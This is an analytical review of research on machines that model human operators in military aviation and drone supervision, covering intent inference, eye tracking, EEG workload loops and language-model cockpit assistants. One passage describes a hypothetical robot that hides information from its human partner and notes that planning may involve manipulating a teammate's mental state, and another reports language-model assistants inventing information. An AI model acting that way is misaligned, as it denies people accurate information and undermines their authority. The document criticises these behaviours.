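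A second machine predicts from the video task that the operator will look up at about 30 seconds. It adds 15 seconds for understanding and rerouting, calculates that a new route at 45 seconds will be soon enough, and does not interrupt. If the battery were only 40 seconds away, the machine would calculate that waiting was too slow and sound an alarm at once. If the operator responded within 2 seconds, the new route would be ready at 17 seconds, but the alarm would have interrupted the identification.

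If the identification takes 50 seconds instead of the predicted 30, the new route won't be ready until 65 seconds, when the drone is already within range. The machine can guard against this by working back from the deadline. A new route is ready 17 seconds after an alarm, so if the operator still hasn't looked, the alarm must sound by 43 seconds, and preferably a little earlier.

That safeguard needs an eye tracker and a clock but no cognitive model. A prediction becomes more useful when some moments are better for interrupting than others. If the machine can predict that the operator will have a short break at 20 seconds and then be busy for a minute, it can give the warning during the break.

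Delays of this kind reduce the number of drones one person can supervise. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* added several kinds of waiting time to a simulation, including time drones spent queuing for the operator's attention and delays caused by lost situation awareness. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67%. Lost situation awareness was the main cause, and it reduced capacity by 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions.

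*Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, a 2013 study by Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues involving the US Naval Research Laboratory, tested a real version of the second machine. Participants guided five simulated drones around 18 hazards while also searching photographs for targets. Twice a second, a model estimated whether the participant would fail to save a drone. It used how soon the drone would reach the hazard, how long the participant had taken to look at the relevant objects, and how often their eyes had settled on irrelevant ones. When the risk was high enough, the hazard flashed.

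In one experiment, participants made fewer errors with these accurate cues than with cues that flashed a random hazard at the same moments. This is a weak test, since a misleading cue could easily do harm. A more informative comparison used cues that appeared as soon as a drone was on course for a hazard. These early cues led to more errors of memory and planning. The researchers had expected this because a person with time to spare may deal with something else first and not return. Cues timed by the model came later and led to more errors of perception, such as not noticing the problem in time. A model that delays a warning to spare the operator may therefore replace one kind of error with another.

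Langley and MacLellan (2025), in *Abstract Models of Human-AI Teams*, propose simulating both the person and the machine to compare such designs before anyone builds them. A simulation could compare many more delays than this example does, but its results would depend on how realistically it modeled the person.

### Tracing pilots with ACT-R and EEG

In *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues (2020) built something close to Blaha's Human Models node. They combined an ACT-R model of a pilot with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their 24 participants were mostly military pilots and averaged 3,230 flying hours.

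Each participant first sat at a desk and counted a rare tone among frequent ones. The researchers used recordings of each person's brain activity during this task to train a classifier for that person, which distinguished the brain's response to a tone that mattered from its response to one that didn't. The classifiers were right 86% of the time on average, above the 78% required to be significantly better than chance. The researchers excluded three people whose classifiers failed, partly because of technical problems.

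The participants then flew a simulated business jet alone from Ingolstadt-Manching to Kassel. They received instructions from air traffic control and dealt with faults including a failed fuel pump and an engine fire. The analysis covered 210 events, ten for each of the remaining 21 pilots.

The basic ACT-R model represented a pilot who always responds correctly. When the fuel pump failed, it went through these steps:

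1. It registered a sound, started counting seconds and recognised the sound as an alert.
2. It moved its attention to the warning display and read the message.
3. It called up the checklist and memorised the first item, which was to switch off the pump.
4. It simulated pressing the switch and worked through the rest of the checklist.
5. After 25 seconds, it checked whether the real pilot had pressed the switch.

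This model matched what the pilots did in 72% of events, so a machine that assumed a prompt and correct response would have been wrong about experienced aircrew more than a quarter of the time. Some of the mismatches may only have been slow responses, because the researchers counted any response after 25 seconds as a miss.

A second version of the model also used the EEG. If the pilot's brain responded to a message as it had to an unimportant tone, the model no longer predicted a correct response. The match rose to 87%, and Klaproth and colleagues concluded that EEG can help a machine detect whether pilots have processed an alert.

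The scoring method makes this conclusion doubtful because the EEG was used only to explain failures. When a pilot responded correctly, the event counted as a match whatever the EEG showed, so adding the EEG could raise the score but never lower it. A 72% match leaves 58 of the 210 events unexplained. The paper's analysis of the failures also gives 58, although the paper gives 48 elsewhere. The EEG accounted for about 30 of the 58. Tossing a coin for each failure would have accounted for 29 on average and raised the match to 86%.

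A fairer test would include how often the classifier labelled a message unimportant before the pilot responded correctly, but the researchers do not report this. They found no significant relationship between the EEG result and the kind of failure. If the EEG had been detecting messages that pilots never took in, one might expect it to pick out the 22 cases with no response more often than the 36 with a wrong response.

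Klaproth and colleagues ran the models on recorded data after the flights, so no pilot received help from them. They believe the method could work during a flight without much change, though the classifier might need fresh training data before each flight. Their study shows that researchers can connect a cognitive architecture to a pilot's actions and brain signals, but not that the brain signals improved the model or that a pilot would fly better with its help.

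### Tracking what the operator last saw

A much simpler operator model has produced better evidence of a benefit. Schwerd and Schulte (2021), in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, used an eye tracker in a simulated fast jet. Their program stores the value that each instrument showed when the pilot last looked at it, and treats this as what the pilot believes. It then calculates an "awareness deviation":

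AD = 1 − e^(−|d|/c)

The difference between the stored value and the present one is d, and c is a difference that the designer considers substantial. For airspeed, c was 30 knots. If the pilot last saw 300 knots and the aircraft is now flying at 330, AD is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AD stays above the alert limit of 0.6 for two seconds, a synthetic voice names the parameter. When the pilot looks at the instrument, AD returns to zero.

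Ten pilots flew for half an hour without the alerts and then for half an hour with them. Their speed errors fell significantly with the alerts. Altitude errors also fell and errors in following the route rose, but both changes could have been due to chance. The average time to notice a new message fell from 7.9 seconds to 3.2, mainly because a few very long delays disappeared. Schwerd and Schulte acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone flew with the alerts second. They compared their system only with having no alerts, so an ordinary alarm that sounded whenever the speed was wrong might have helped as much.

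The model's main weakness is that it assumes a pilot still believes whatever they saw when they last looked. A pilot who has just started a turn can expect the heading to change without watching it. The program treated such expected changes as unnoticed, and sometimes gave an alert when the aircraft was where it should have been. Pilots lost trust after a few of these false alerts, and those who were already busy became more stressed. Schwerd and Schulte suggest waiting longer before alerting a pilot to predictable changes, which would build some of the pilot's expectations into the model. In *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement* (2022), they began adapting the method for fighters by analysing the goals and tasks of eight fighter pilots.

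Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested a similar idea in a simulated command centre, and varied the order of the trials so that practice would not favour either condition. Twenty-five students, most of them in military training programmes, protected a convoy with three drones. The experimenters called them away twice in each trial to imitate the interruptions of a real command post. If a participant did not look at the relevant part of the map within three seconds of an important change, such as the loss of a drone, the display added a message, a colour change or a flashing box. Participants performed significantly better with these cues than without them, although 88% did not notice the cues. This study also compared the cues only with no cues at all, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from eye tracking and how much from a clearer display.

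Jei and colleagues also found that people who looked at critical areas longer and more often tended to perform worse. A long look may mean confusion, so a machine cannot treat more looking as a sign of better understanding. Schwerd and Schulte add that instruments in a real cockpit are often too close together for an eye tracker to show which one the pilot is reading, and that people sometimes look straight at something and fail to see it.

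Blaha's design needs a steady supply of such observations, but even in a laboratory the sensors did not provide it for everyone. Jei and colleagues lost the data from two participants' trials with the cues because they could not calibrate the eye tracker. Gartenberg and colleagues excluded seven of 29 people from their first experiment because of eye-tracking problems. An operational machine would still have to work with people like these, so it needs a safe way to behave when it has no reliable estimate of its operator.

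### A robot that plans around its teammate

Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017), in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, made a parallel proposal for robots. They started from sense-model-plan-act, a standard cycle in robotics that resembles Boyd's loop. Blaha adds her human models to the Orient stage and lets them influence the rest. Chakraborti and colleagues change every step:

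- **Sense:** the robot actively looks for evidence of what its teammate intends, knows and believes, and can ask directly.
- **Model:** its picture of the world includes the teammate's goals, workload and trust, as well as how its own actions will affect them.
- **Plan:** it chooses actions that its teammate will understand and expect.
- **Act:** it communicates as well as moves, and even the path it takes can show the teammate what it intends.

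The proposal illustrates this with an imagined search-and-rescue team. A robot infers that its human partner needs a medical kit and doesn't know where to find one. The robot has other commitments, so it leaves its own kit in a hallway where it expects the partner to pass and tells the partner it is there. Later it borrows equipment from another team but doesn't tell its partner, because it judges that the partner already has too much to do.

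This proposal fills a gap in Blaha's, which includes little about how the machine should learn what it needs to know. It also gives the machine more ways to do harm. If the robot overestimates its partner's workload, the partner needlessly loses track of the robot and the equipment. Chakraborti and colleagues say that planning may involve manipulating a teammate's mental state, which would be hard to reconcile with the operator's authority over a weapon.

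Both proposals also assume that the person and the machine share a goal. But a shared mission, such as rescuers' search for survivors, doesn't settle every choice. In the drone example, the operator might see the warning and keep the drone on course because it is about to find a missile launcher. An eye tracker would show that the operator had looked at the warning, but not that they had accepted the risk. A machine that put the drone's survival first would treat this deliberate choice as a mistake.

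### What people can learn about the machine

Blaha argues that machines have an advantage here because engineers can program them with models of human thinking, but nobody can program a person to reason like a machine. The advantage depends on how accurate the models are, and the ACT-R pilot that always responded correctly predicted real pilots' behavior poorly.

People also don't need to reason like a machine to predict it. A Patriot operator could have learned that a descending friendly aircraft with no IFF reply might appear as a missile, without knowing how the software made the calculation. Blaha's 2019 paper acknowledges that people on these teams need a mental model of the machine but leaves the subject for later work. Designers can help by making the machine more predictable, but they can't do the same with its operator.

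Teaching operators how the machine models them may change the behaviour that the model depends on. Schwerd and Schulte did not explain their alerts to the pilots beforehand. The pilots found the alerts confusing, so Schwerd and Schulte recommended training, but they also warned that nobody knows how pilots would behave once they understood the system. A pilot who knows that a glance at the airspeed resets the alert could silence it without reading the number, and the program would wrongly record that the pilot knew the speed.

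## The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate: inferring intent from a library of tasks

In the 1990s the US Army funded the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a computer system that estimated what a helicopter crew was trying to do and rearranged the cockpit displays to suit. It compared the pilots' actions with a library of tasks that its designers had written in advance. One of the models Blaha imagined for a future fighter recognises a manoeuvre from the pilot's control movements. The Associate had a working version of such a model two decades before her proposal. Eight pilots tested the system in a simulator in 1998, and it later flew in a prototype Apache attack helicopter.

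### The fighter programme it came from

The US Air Force began work on such systems in the early 1980s, according to *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006). From 1986 to 1992 it ran the Pilot's Associate programme with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009) describes software that analysed the aircraft's systems and surroundings and recommended tactics in real time. The software consisted of several cooperating expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) explains that DARPA also wanted a demanding application on which to test speech processing and parallel computing.

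A fighter pilot has little time to explain anything to a computer. In *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, McCoy and Boys suggested that software could infer the pilot's intent by running a human performance model backwards. Designers already used such models to predict behaviour. Given a situation, the model determines the demands on the pilot, selects a plan and a procedure for carrying it out, and predicts what the pilot will do. The software would start from what the pilot did and work back to the procedure, the plan and the demands, which in Boyd's terms means reconstructing the orientation from the action.

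Working backward from an action to a procedure is harder because one action can belong to many procedures. McCoy and Boys proposed using context to narrow the choice, such as the stage of the mission, the current threats and the tasks the pilot has just finished. For example, a pilot who opens the systems menu could want any of several pages, but probably wants the detailed engine page if the engine has been giving trouble.

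They also considered what the software should conclude when an action doesn't fit the procedure it has inferred. The inference may have been wrong, or the pilot may have started a second procedure alongside the first, forgotten a step, or needed information that the cockpit didn't show. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the control movements could be identical in all of them.

### Tasks, context and the Crew Intent Estimator

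The Army's version was developed under a five-year, $80 million contract, the Army's largest research and development commitment at the time. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) gives the fullest description of how the system handled intent. Miller, of Honeywell, wrote it with Matthew Hannen of Boeing, and both companies were helping to build the system.

The helicopter's pilot and copilot each had three screens that could show many pages. The software that managed those screens drew on two shared records. The Context Model held the current estimate of the state of the aircraft and its surroundings. The Task Network held every task that a crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative ways of performing each one. Before take-off, the relevant tasks were arranged into a plan for the mission. A pilot's action or an outside event could meet a task's conditions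 for starting or finishing, so the network always contained an up-to-date list of the tasks that the crew had completed, were doing and would do next.

A list of this kind is accurate as long as the crew follows the plan. The Crew Intent Estimator handled departures from the plan by comparing the pilots' actions and outside events with the planned tasks. It used stored knowledge of each task's goals and side effects to judge whether the crew had switched to a different goal. If so, it changed the active tasks in the Task Network, and the rest of the system worked from the new list.

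The technique is called template-based plan recognition. A template is a stored description of the actions that a plan normally produces, and the software looks for the template that best fits what the crew is doing. Miller leaves the details to an earlier conference paper, Andes's *Assuring Human-Centeredness in Intelligent Rotorcraft Cockpits* (1997), so the example here is invented and simplified. Suppose the template for reacting to an enemy contains four actions: turning sharply off the route, dropping behind a ridge, swinging a weapon towards one side and calling the wingman. The template for avoiding an obstacle contains only the sharp turn. After the turn, both templates fit. Once the pilot has also dropped behind a ridge and swung the gun to the left, only the enemy template accounts for all the actions.

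The designer must decide how many matching actions are enough. If the software waits for all four, it will rarely be wrong, but the crew may have dealt with the threat before the displays change. If it waits for only two, the displays will change sooner, but they will sometimes change when the pilot is doing something else.

### Small-arms fire that no sensor detects

Miller illustrates the system with a scenario that lasts about two minutes. A crew is flying towards an area it has orders to reconnoitre when it meets an unexpected enemy. The Army has a drill for this, called actions on contact. If the helicopter's sensors detect the enemy, the detection activates the drill in the Task Network. But the sensors of the time could not detect rifle or machine-gun fire, so the Context Model would contain no threat.

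The crew's behaviour still changes. The pilot begins to manoeuvre evasively, one of the crew swings a weapon towards the source of the fire and somebody uses the radio. The Crew Intent Estimator matches this pattern to the template for actions on contact, and the system responds in several steps:

1. The Estimator adds actions on contact to the active tasks. Its subtasks include a manoeuvre to make the helicopter harder to detect, a sensor scan to find out what the threat is and a spot report to headquarters.
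2. The software looks up what information each active task requires and ranks these needs by importance.
3. The crew's three screens will generally show a sensor page, a tactical map and a flight page. On the map, threat symbols replace navigation symbols and the view zooms in on the area of the contact.
4. If the crew then acts as though it means to fight, the Estimator activates an attack task. The copilot's flight page may give way to a weapons page, and a window recommending a firing position opens where it will cover as little important information as possible.
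5. When the crew leaves the area, the navigation symbols return.

The main benefit is that the pilots do not have to call up pages by hand while under fire. The software has inferred only what the crew is doing, so it can't show them where the fire is coming from.

Evasive manoeuvres are evidence that the pilot thinks the helicopter is under fire. A pilot who mistook a reflection for a muzzle flash would manoeuvre in the same way and get the same pages. Those pages would still be useful, since a pilot who suspects an attack needs the sensor page to check. But treating the manoeuvre as proof of an enemy would be dangerous. The crew of the Vincennes acted as if a fighter were attacking them, and a computer that took their behaviour as evidence of a fighter would have reinforced their mistake. A designer can avoid this by keeping the Context Model separate from the Task Network, so that the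 drill can be active while the record of detected threats remains empty.

### Dividing up the work

The design also used the list of tasks to assign work, choosing for each upcoming task among divisions of labour that the pilots had approved beforehand. For example, the copilot might write the spot report alone, the computer might write it for the copilot to approve, or the computer might send it without approval. The pilots could also mark one of these options as strongly preferred.

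The software then estimated how much work each option would leave for the crew and counted the ways it differed from what they expected to see. It combined these into a score and, if time allowed, looked for an arrangement with a better score. It estimated workload from the list of tasks, an approach that a later German helicopter associate took much further. Most recalculations changed nothing the crew could see, because the design gave weight to keeping the displays stable.

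Mistakes about intent matter more once the machine also takes over work. If the Estimator wrongly activates actions on contact, the pilot may only have to glance at an unwanted sensor page and press a key. But if the pilots have allowed the computer to send spot reports by itself, headquarters could receive a report of an enemy that doesn't exist.

### Four buttons for correcting the machine

Earlier associate systems had given pilots no direct way to see what the machine had inferred about them. The Army's cockpit had four small illuminated buttons at the upper right of each pilot's main instrument panel. They showed, in text, the current phase of the mission and the most important task for the pilot, for the copilot and for the computer. A pilot who disagreed could press a button and enter a different task.

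Because the crew can correct the Estimator with the buttons, it does not have to be right every time. The buttons also help a pilot understand a sudden change of display, which the pilots in Schwerd and Schulte's experiment could not do when unexplained alerts interrupted them. But a correction takes time and attention, which the crew has least of when it has just come under fire. A pilot too busy to look at the buttons will discover a wrong inference only when a page disappears.

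### The 1998 simulation

In February and March 1998, four two-pilot crews tested the system in Boeing's simulator at Mesa, Arizona. Each pilot first had about 14 hours of classroom teaching and 11 hours of practice over two weeks. Every crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. In the full missions, the crews chose their own tactics while other people played the operations centre, the artillery and the wingmen.

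The crews flew half the missions with the associate and half without it. In both cases they had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment. Miller's team varied the order of the full missions so that practice would not favour either condition. Schwerd and Schulte's experiment lacked this safeguard.

The simulation left out much of the system. The builders lacked the time and money to include the division of work between crew and computer, and the Crew Intent Estimator could recognise only one drill, actions on contact. The simulation therefore tested only the inference of that drill and its effect on the displays.

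Pilots answered questionnaires with five-point scales. They rated how often the Estimator recognised actions on contact when it should at 4.15 on average ("frequently"), and how often it activated the drill when they intended to continue past the threat at 2.40 (between "seldom" and "now and then"). The four buttons scored between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness, where 4 meant "of considerable use", although some pilots complained that they had not had enough training with them.

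Before the test, the team had set an average of 3.5 as the standard for the four display functions: choosing pages, choosing symbols, placing windows, and moving and zooming the map. Three of the four met it. Pilots reported overriding the display functions between seldom and now and then, and rated the software's behaviour as almost always predictable. They could switch off any of the functions, but all eight pilots left everything on during the full missions. Miller takes this as a sign of trust, but they may also have done so because they had come to test the system.

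Pilots' average score on NASA's Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, fell from 57 out of 100 without the associate to 46 with it, a statistically significant difference. Among the ratings Miller reports, time pressure fell most, from 62 to 46. Pilots also rated themselves more than half a point more effective, on a five-point scale, across four types of mission task. But their answers to the workload questionnaire's question about performance showed no reliable improvement. Miller suggests that on that question pilots judged themselves against what they should have achieved with the equipment they had.

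These results are better evidence for the associate as a whole than for its inference of intent. The version with the associate also included software that combined sensor data, assessed threats and suggested routes and attacks, and any of these could have reduced the workload. A better test of the inference would have included a group of pilots who had the same display layouts but called up the right one themselves with a single button press. If those pilots had done as well, the Estimator would have added little.

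The accuracy ratings are also weaker evidence than they look, because "frequently" is a pilot's impression after an hour's flying, and pilots may not notice an inference that changes nothing on their screens. Measuring the hit rate would require comparing the software's log with what the crew said they had intended at each moment. Miller wrote that the performance data had not yet been analyzed, so the paper can show that crews felt more effective and less burdened, but not whether they flew better missions.

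His list of planned improvements includes making the Estimator better at separating actions on contact from a deliberate attack. In both cases, the crew turns sharply, points its sensors and weapons at something and talks on the radio. A fighter pilot in a steep turn may likewise be attacking or evading, and here that ambiguity was causing errors in a working system.

### Into the air

Boeing (1998) announced six months of flight tests of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in an Apache Longbow prototype. Boeing (1999) reported that it had completed two months of flying at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with more than 91 successful sorties. The aviation journalist Ramon Lopez then wrote that the Army was going to fit the system to Apaches during an upgrade, and that a variant had been incorporated into an experimental unmanned combat aircraft.

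The sorties are good evidence that the software could run on a real helicopter with real sensors. Their number is not evidence of how often the Estimator was right, and an announced plan to install the system doesn't establish that crews used it in service. Robertson's *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*, a conference paper by Boeing engineers, covers the trials.

### What a library cannot contain

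Miller gives good reasons for building the system around tasks. Army planners had worked out procedures at every level, from overall strategy to the individual mission, and pilots trained in them extensively. A pilot surprised by the enemy would probably fall back on a drill, so the designers could use the manuals to learn what that pilot was likely to do and need. Miller also accepts that a designer may sometimes sacrifice the operator's autonomy for a faster reaction, a view many later writers on human control would dispute.

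The software can misread the crew's intent when they do something outside its task library. For example, a pilot might deliberately fly into view to draw fire from an enemy gunner and reveal the gunner's position to the wingman. Without a template for this, the software might match the maneuver to an attack and bring up the weapons page. Or it might match the maneuver to actions on contact with a step missing, since the pilot has not taken cover. The second match would be worse, because a system built on McCoy and Boys's principles could treat the omission as an error and prompt the pilot to correct it. The four buttons would not help much either, since the software cannot look up the information needs of a task that isn't in the network.

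Adding more templates only partly solves this. Each new template covers another tactic but also overlaps with existing ones, and the Estimator was already confusing two common tasks. Methods that assign a probability to each possible goal can at least show when two explanations are almost equally likely, and McCoy and Boys had suggested expressing the software's confidence in a procedure this way. These methods would still miss the pilot's actual goal if it were not on the list.

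Template matching also assumes that the pilot is acting on purpose. A wounded or disoriented pilot might weave in a way that matches the template for evasion, and the helicopter would then display threat symbols when the pilot needed help staying level. McCoy and Boys expected a separate monitor to watch for loss of consciousness and excessive workload. The Army system's workload estimate could not replace such a monitor, because it depended on which tasks were active and would have been the same for a healthy pilot and an injured one.

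### The Stanford assistant

In January 2026 Stanford University described a cockpit assistant that it had tested with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The assistant runs on an iPad and helps pilots deal with emergencies. When a warning light comes on, pilots normally leaf through checklists and manuals, but the assistant searches them and returns guidance within seconds. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) compares it to a very advanced version of a computer's "find" command, and FlightGlobal also describes it as a kind of search function. The assistant answers requests, and neither account mentions it inferring what the pilot is trying to achieve.

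An earlier prototype from the same laboratory, described in *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of how such a tool works. It connects a language model to a simulated Airbus A320neo. Schlichting also worked on the iPad assistant, though the two systems may differ. The prototype stays in the background until the pilot asks something or the aircraft issues a master warning or master caution, its two general alarms. It then collects the flight data and fault messages, retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the manuals, adds the weather and runways at nearby airports, and passes all this to the language model, which writes a recommendation.

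These triggers are much simpler than the Army's. An alarm is either on or off, and when asking a question, the pilot says directly what they want to know. The assistant can't confuse an attack with an evasive turn because it doesn't try to recognise either. But it would do nothing for the helicopter crew under rifle fire until they asked or a bullet caused damage that set off an alarm.

The prototype still assumes that a pilot in trouble intends to land safely and soon. In one test scenario, two hydraulic pumps fail on the final approach to Seattle in bad weather, and the system advises the pilot to continue and land before anything else fails. For an airliner, the assumption is almost always correct. A military crew with the same failure might be on their way to pick up wounded soldiers, or might have only enemy territory to land in. They could explain this to the assistant in a typed message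 if they had time.

Evidence that the Stanford assistant helps is still lacking. Twenty-four pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without, so that the researchers could measure workload, decisions and the diagnosis of obscure faults. Beach reported that the analysis was unfinished, and no results appear to have followed by October 2026. Schlichting and colleagues had feedback from only three professional pilots. They found that those who followed the prototype's advice resolved the problem faster, but acknowledged that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. All three pilots wanted to speak to the prototype instead of typing, and the Stanford team has since built a version that talks and can process images.

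A wrong answer could be more dangerous than a slow one. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues had 23 pilots fly simulations of real fatal accidents. A simple assistant that gave occasional alerts without being asked improved safety dramatically, but carelessly designed assistants based on language models could increase the number of fatal accidents because the models invented information. The Stanford team says it worked extensively to reduce such errors. Its assistant also avoids interrupting a pilot who hasn't asked for help, so it misses problems that the pilot hasn't noticed.

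Some of these tools have already reached operational aircraft. In August and September 2026, the Californian company Beacon AI flew an assistant called Murdock on three Air Force KC-46A tankers, for 20 hours in total over five flights. Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026) reports the company's statement that Murdock reads data from the aircraft's electronics, gives the crew information in real time, and leaves every decision to them. Like Boeing's tally of sorties at Yuma, the company's figures show that the equipment works on board, but its benefit to the crew has not yet been measured.

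## Drone and aircraft experiments that read the operator's body

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate estimated workload from the list of active tasks, so it could not detect that a pilot was injured, exhausted or struggling with work that others found easy. Other researchers have tried to get this information from sensors on the operator's body. The sensors provide continuous data without the operator having to answer questions, and they may give earlier warning than mistakes do. Kostenko, Rauffet and Coppin (2022), in *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data*, point out that experienced operators find ways to keep their main tasks going under strain. Their performance declines only slightly before it collapses, and by then it may be too late for the machine to help.

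The usual sensors record activity in the brain, heart and eyes. Software measures the power in each frequency band of an EEG recording. The most important bands here are theta (about 4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30). As a task gets harder, theta power tends to rise at the front of the head and alpha power tends to fall further back. Heart sensors measure heart rate and its variability, which is how much the interval between beats changes. Eye trackers record gaze, blinks and pupil width. Kostenko and colleagues consider EEG the most sensitive of these measures but also the most intrusive. They rule out skin conductance, which reflects sweating, for live monitoring because it rises quickly after a stimulus but falls too slowly.

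### The NASA loop

*Biocybernetic System Evaluates Indices of Operator Engagement in Automated Task* (1995) describes a system that Pope, Bogart and Bartolome built at NASA, which changed the division of work between person and machine according to the person's brain activity. In such a biocybernetic loop, the machine changes the task in response to brain activity, and the changed task then alters that activity.

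The loop needed a number for how engaged the person was. Of the formulas that Pope and his colleagues compared, this one worked best:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Each term is the power in that band. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) explain in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* that beta power increases with arousal and attention, while alpha and theta power increase as these fade. Every two seconds, the software recalculated the index from the last 40 seconds of EEG. In an invented example, a person with a beta power of 6, alpha of 8 and theta of 4 has an index of 0.5. If their attention drifts and the values become 4, 10 and 6, the index falls to 0.25.

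Under negative feedback, the machine countered changes in engagement by giving the person more manual work when engagement fell and automating that work again when it rose. Under positive feedback, it did the reverse, so a person whose attention was drifting got even less to do.

Pope and his colleagues used positive feedback as a test, although nobody would want it in a cockpit. If the index tracks engagement, negative feedback should hold it near a middle level, with the task switching back and forth as needed, while positive feedback should drive it towards an extreme. If the index is only noise, both kinds of feedback should produce much the same pattern. The researchers judged each formula for the index by how clearly it showed the expected contrast.

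This is good evidence that the index responded to the change of task, but weaker evidence that it measured engagement. Muscle activity also adds power at beta frequencies, so an index that rises when somebody takes hold of a joystick may partly reflect movement. The experiment also tested the index itself, so it could not show that the loop improved anyone's piloting.

### Triggering help from a workload estimate

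In 2003, Wilson and Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory trained a neural network on each person's brain, heart and breathing signals to estimate their workload. According to Kostenko and colleagues, it distinguished three levels of workload with 84% accuracy. In a 2007 experiment, Wilson and Russell used classifiers of this kind to trigger help for people running a simulated drone mission, and reported that performance improved.

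Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, describe a similar loop for air traffic control. Their participants were twelve students at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, all near the end of three years of training. The loop worked as follows:

1. Each student handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic while wearing nine EEG electrodes.
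2. The software found the features of frontal theta and parietal alpha that best separated that student's two recordings, gave each a weight and set a threshold between low and high workload.
3. During the test, it scored two-second stretches of EEG eight times a second and averaged the scores over 30 seconds.
4. When the average exceeded the student's threshold, the radar screen changed. When the average dropped below it, the screen changed back.

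The aids hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector and alerts that weren't critical. They also highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio and marked possible collisions with a box that shrank around the aircraft's label. None of them gave the machine control of traffic, so a false trigger would usually do little harm.

Each student completed one 15-minute scenario with the loop on and another with it off, in random order. Both scenarios began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. The aids came on more often in the hard part (p = 0.04). After adjusting for the number of aircraft they were handling, students operated the interface faster with the loop on (p = 0.045). The EEG index was higher in hard traffic than in easy traffic without the aids, but did not differ significantly with them. Students rated their workload lower with the loop on, but not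 significantly (p = 0.068).

These results are encouraging but fragile. Aricò and colleagues ran seven tests, and the four significant results had p-values between 0.03 and 0.045. None would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The EEG index is also a problematic measure of success, because it controlled the aids and because a less cluttered screen might change brain activity even if the student's workload stayed the same.

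The larger problem is that the experiment compared the EEG-triggered aids only with no aids. A simpler radar screen might have helped just as much if it had been on throughout, or come on whenever many aircraft were in the sector. To isolate the EEG's contribution, an experimenter could give another group the same amount of help at random times. If that group did just as well, the sensors would be unnecessary.

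Di Flumeri and colleagues applied Pope's negative feedback to a practical problem, the boredom that General Vane had described among Patriot crews. Fourteen professional Italian air traffic controllers monitored a highly automated airspace in which they seldom had to intervene. When EEG and eye tracking indicated that a controller's vigilance was dropping, the system reduced the automation, and the controller had to do some of the computer's tasks by hand, such as accepting responsibility for each arriving aircraft. Di Flumeri and colleagues report that vigilance declined during long periods of high automation and that the adaptive version kept the controllers more involved.

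This method would be harder to use in a missile battery, because a Patriot crew has little real work for the system to hand back on a quiet night, while an air traffic simulator can always supply another routine aircraft to accept. Berka and colleagues had already tried an EEG workload index in a simulator of Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes. According to Aricò and colleagues, Berka's team found that the index could track workload in real time and be used to reassign tasks.

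### A simulated drone swarm

Kostenko and colleagues worked with the French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation to test whether heart and eye measures alone could indicate that a drone operator was close to losing control. Nobody yet did the job, so they chose 22 young men with scientific training and video game experience to represent future operators. Each participant supervised a simulated swarm that searched an area for hidden vehicles, identified them and neutralised the hostile ones. The 25-minute session began with a two-minute wait, followed by three periods of increasingly frequent targets and messages.

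The software used heartbeat variability and pupil width. To train it, the researchers labeled each moment as easy or hard, based on the number of targets and messages on the screen and how widely the targets were scattered, rather than on the planned difficulty of each period. These labels agreed fairly well with the difficulty ratings participants gave every 90 seconds.

Sensor problems left 17 people with usable data. The best method was a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between categories in the data. Its accuracy depended heavily on whose data it had learned from:

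| Training data | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | 91% | 78% |
| Other people | 83% | 61% |

Accuracy varied widely between risk levels, a serious weakness that the overall figures don't show. When the software had to separate three levels in people it had not seen before, it identified every high-risk moment but only 13% of medium-risk ones. With two levels, it identified 95% of high-risk moments and 54% of low-risk ones. The overall two-level accuracy of 83% implies that roughly 70% of the test data came from high-risk moments, so a program that always answered "high" would have scored about 70%.

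The figures for individuals may be too high for a different reason. The software calculated heart-rate variability from the last 300 heartbeats, or about four minutes, and updated it every second, so readings a few seconds apart were almost identical. If neighbouring readings were divided between the training and test data, the software was partly tested on data much like its training data. Difficulty also increased in the same order for everyone, so a signal that changed only because people grew tired would have looked like a sign of workload.

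The classifications were somewhat related to how participants felt. When the software indicated high risk, participants rated their workload at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 68% of cases. They gave lower ratings in the rest, though self-ratings can also be wrong. Kostenko and colleagues analysed the recordings afterwards, so the software never triggered any help, and its effect on a drone mission remains unknown.

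### Why one signal does not identify one mental state

An experiment can show that pupils widen when a task gets harder, but pupils also widen in dim light, so wide pupils alone don't show that an operator's task is hard. Kostenko and colleagues therefore kept the room's brightness constant, but brightness can't be kept constant for a pilot flying in and out of cloud. A fast heartbeat can likewise mean that a pilot is overloaded, frightened or straining against the force of a tight turn.

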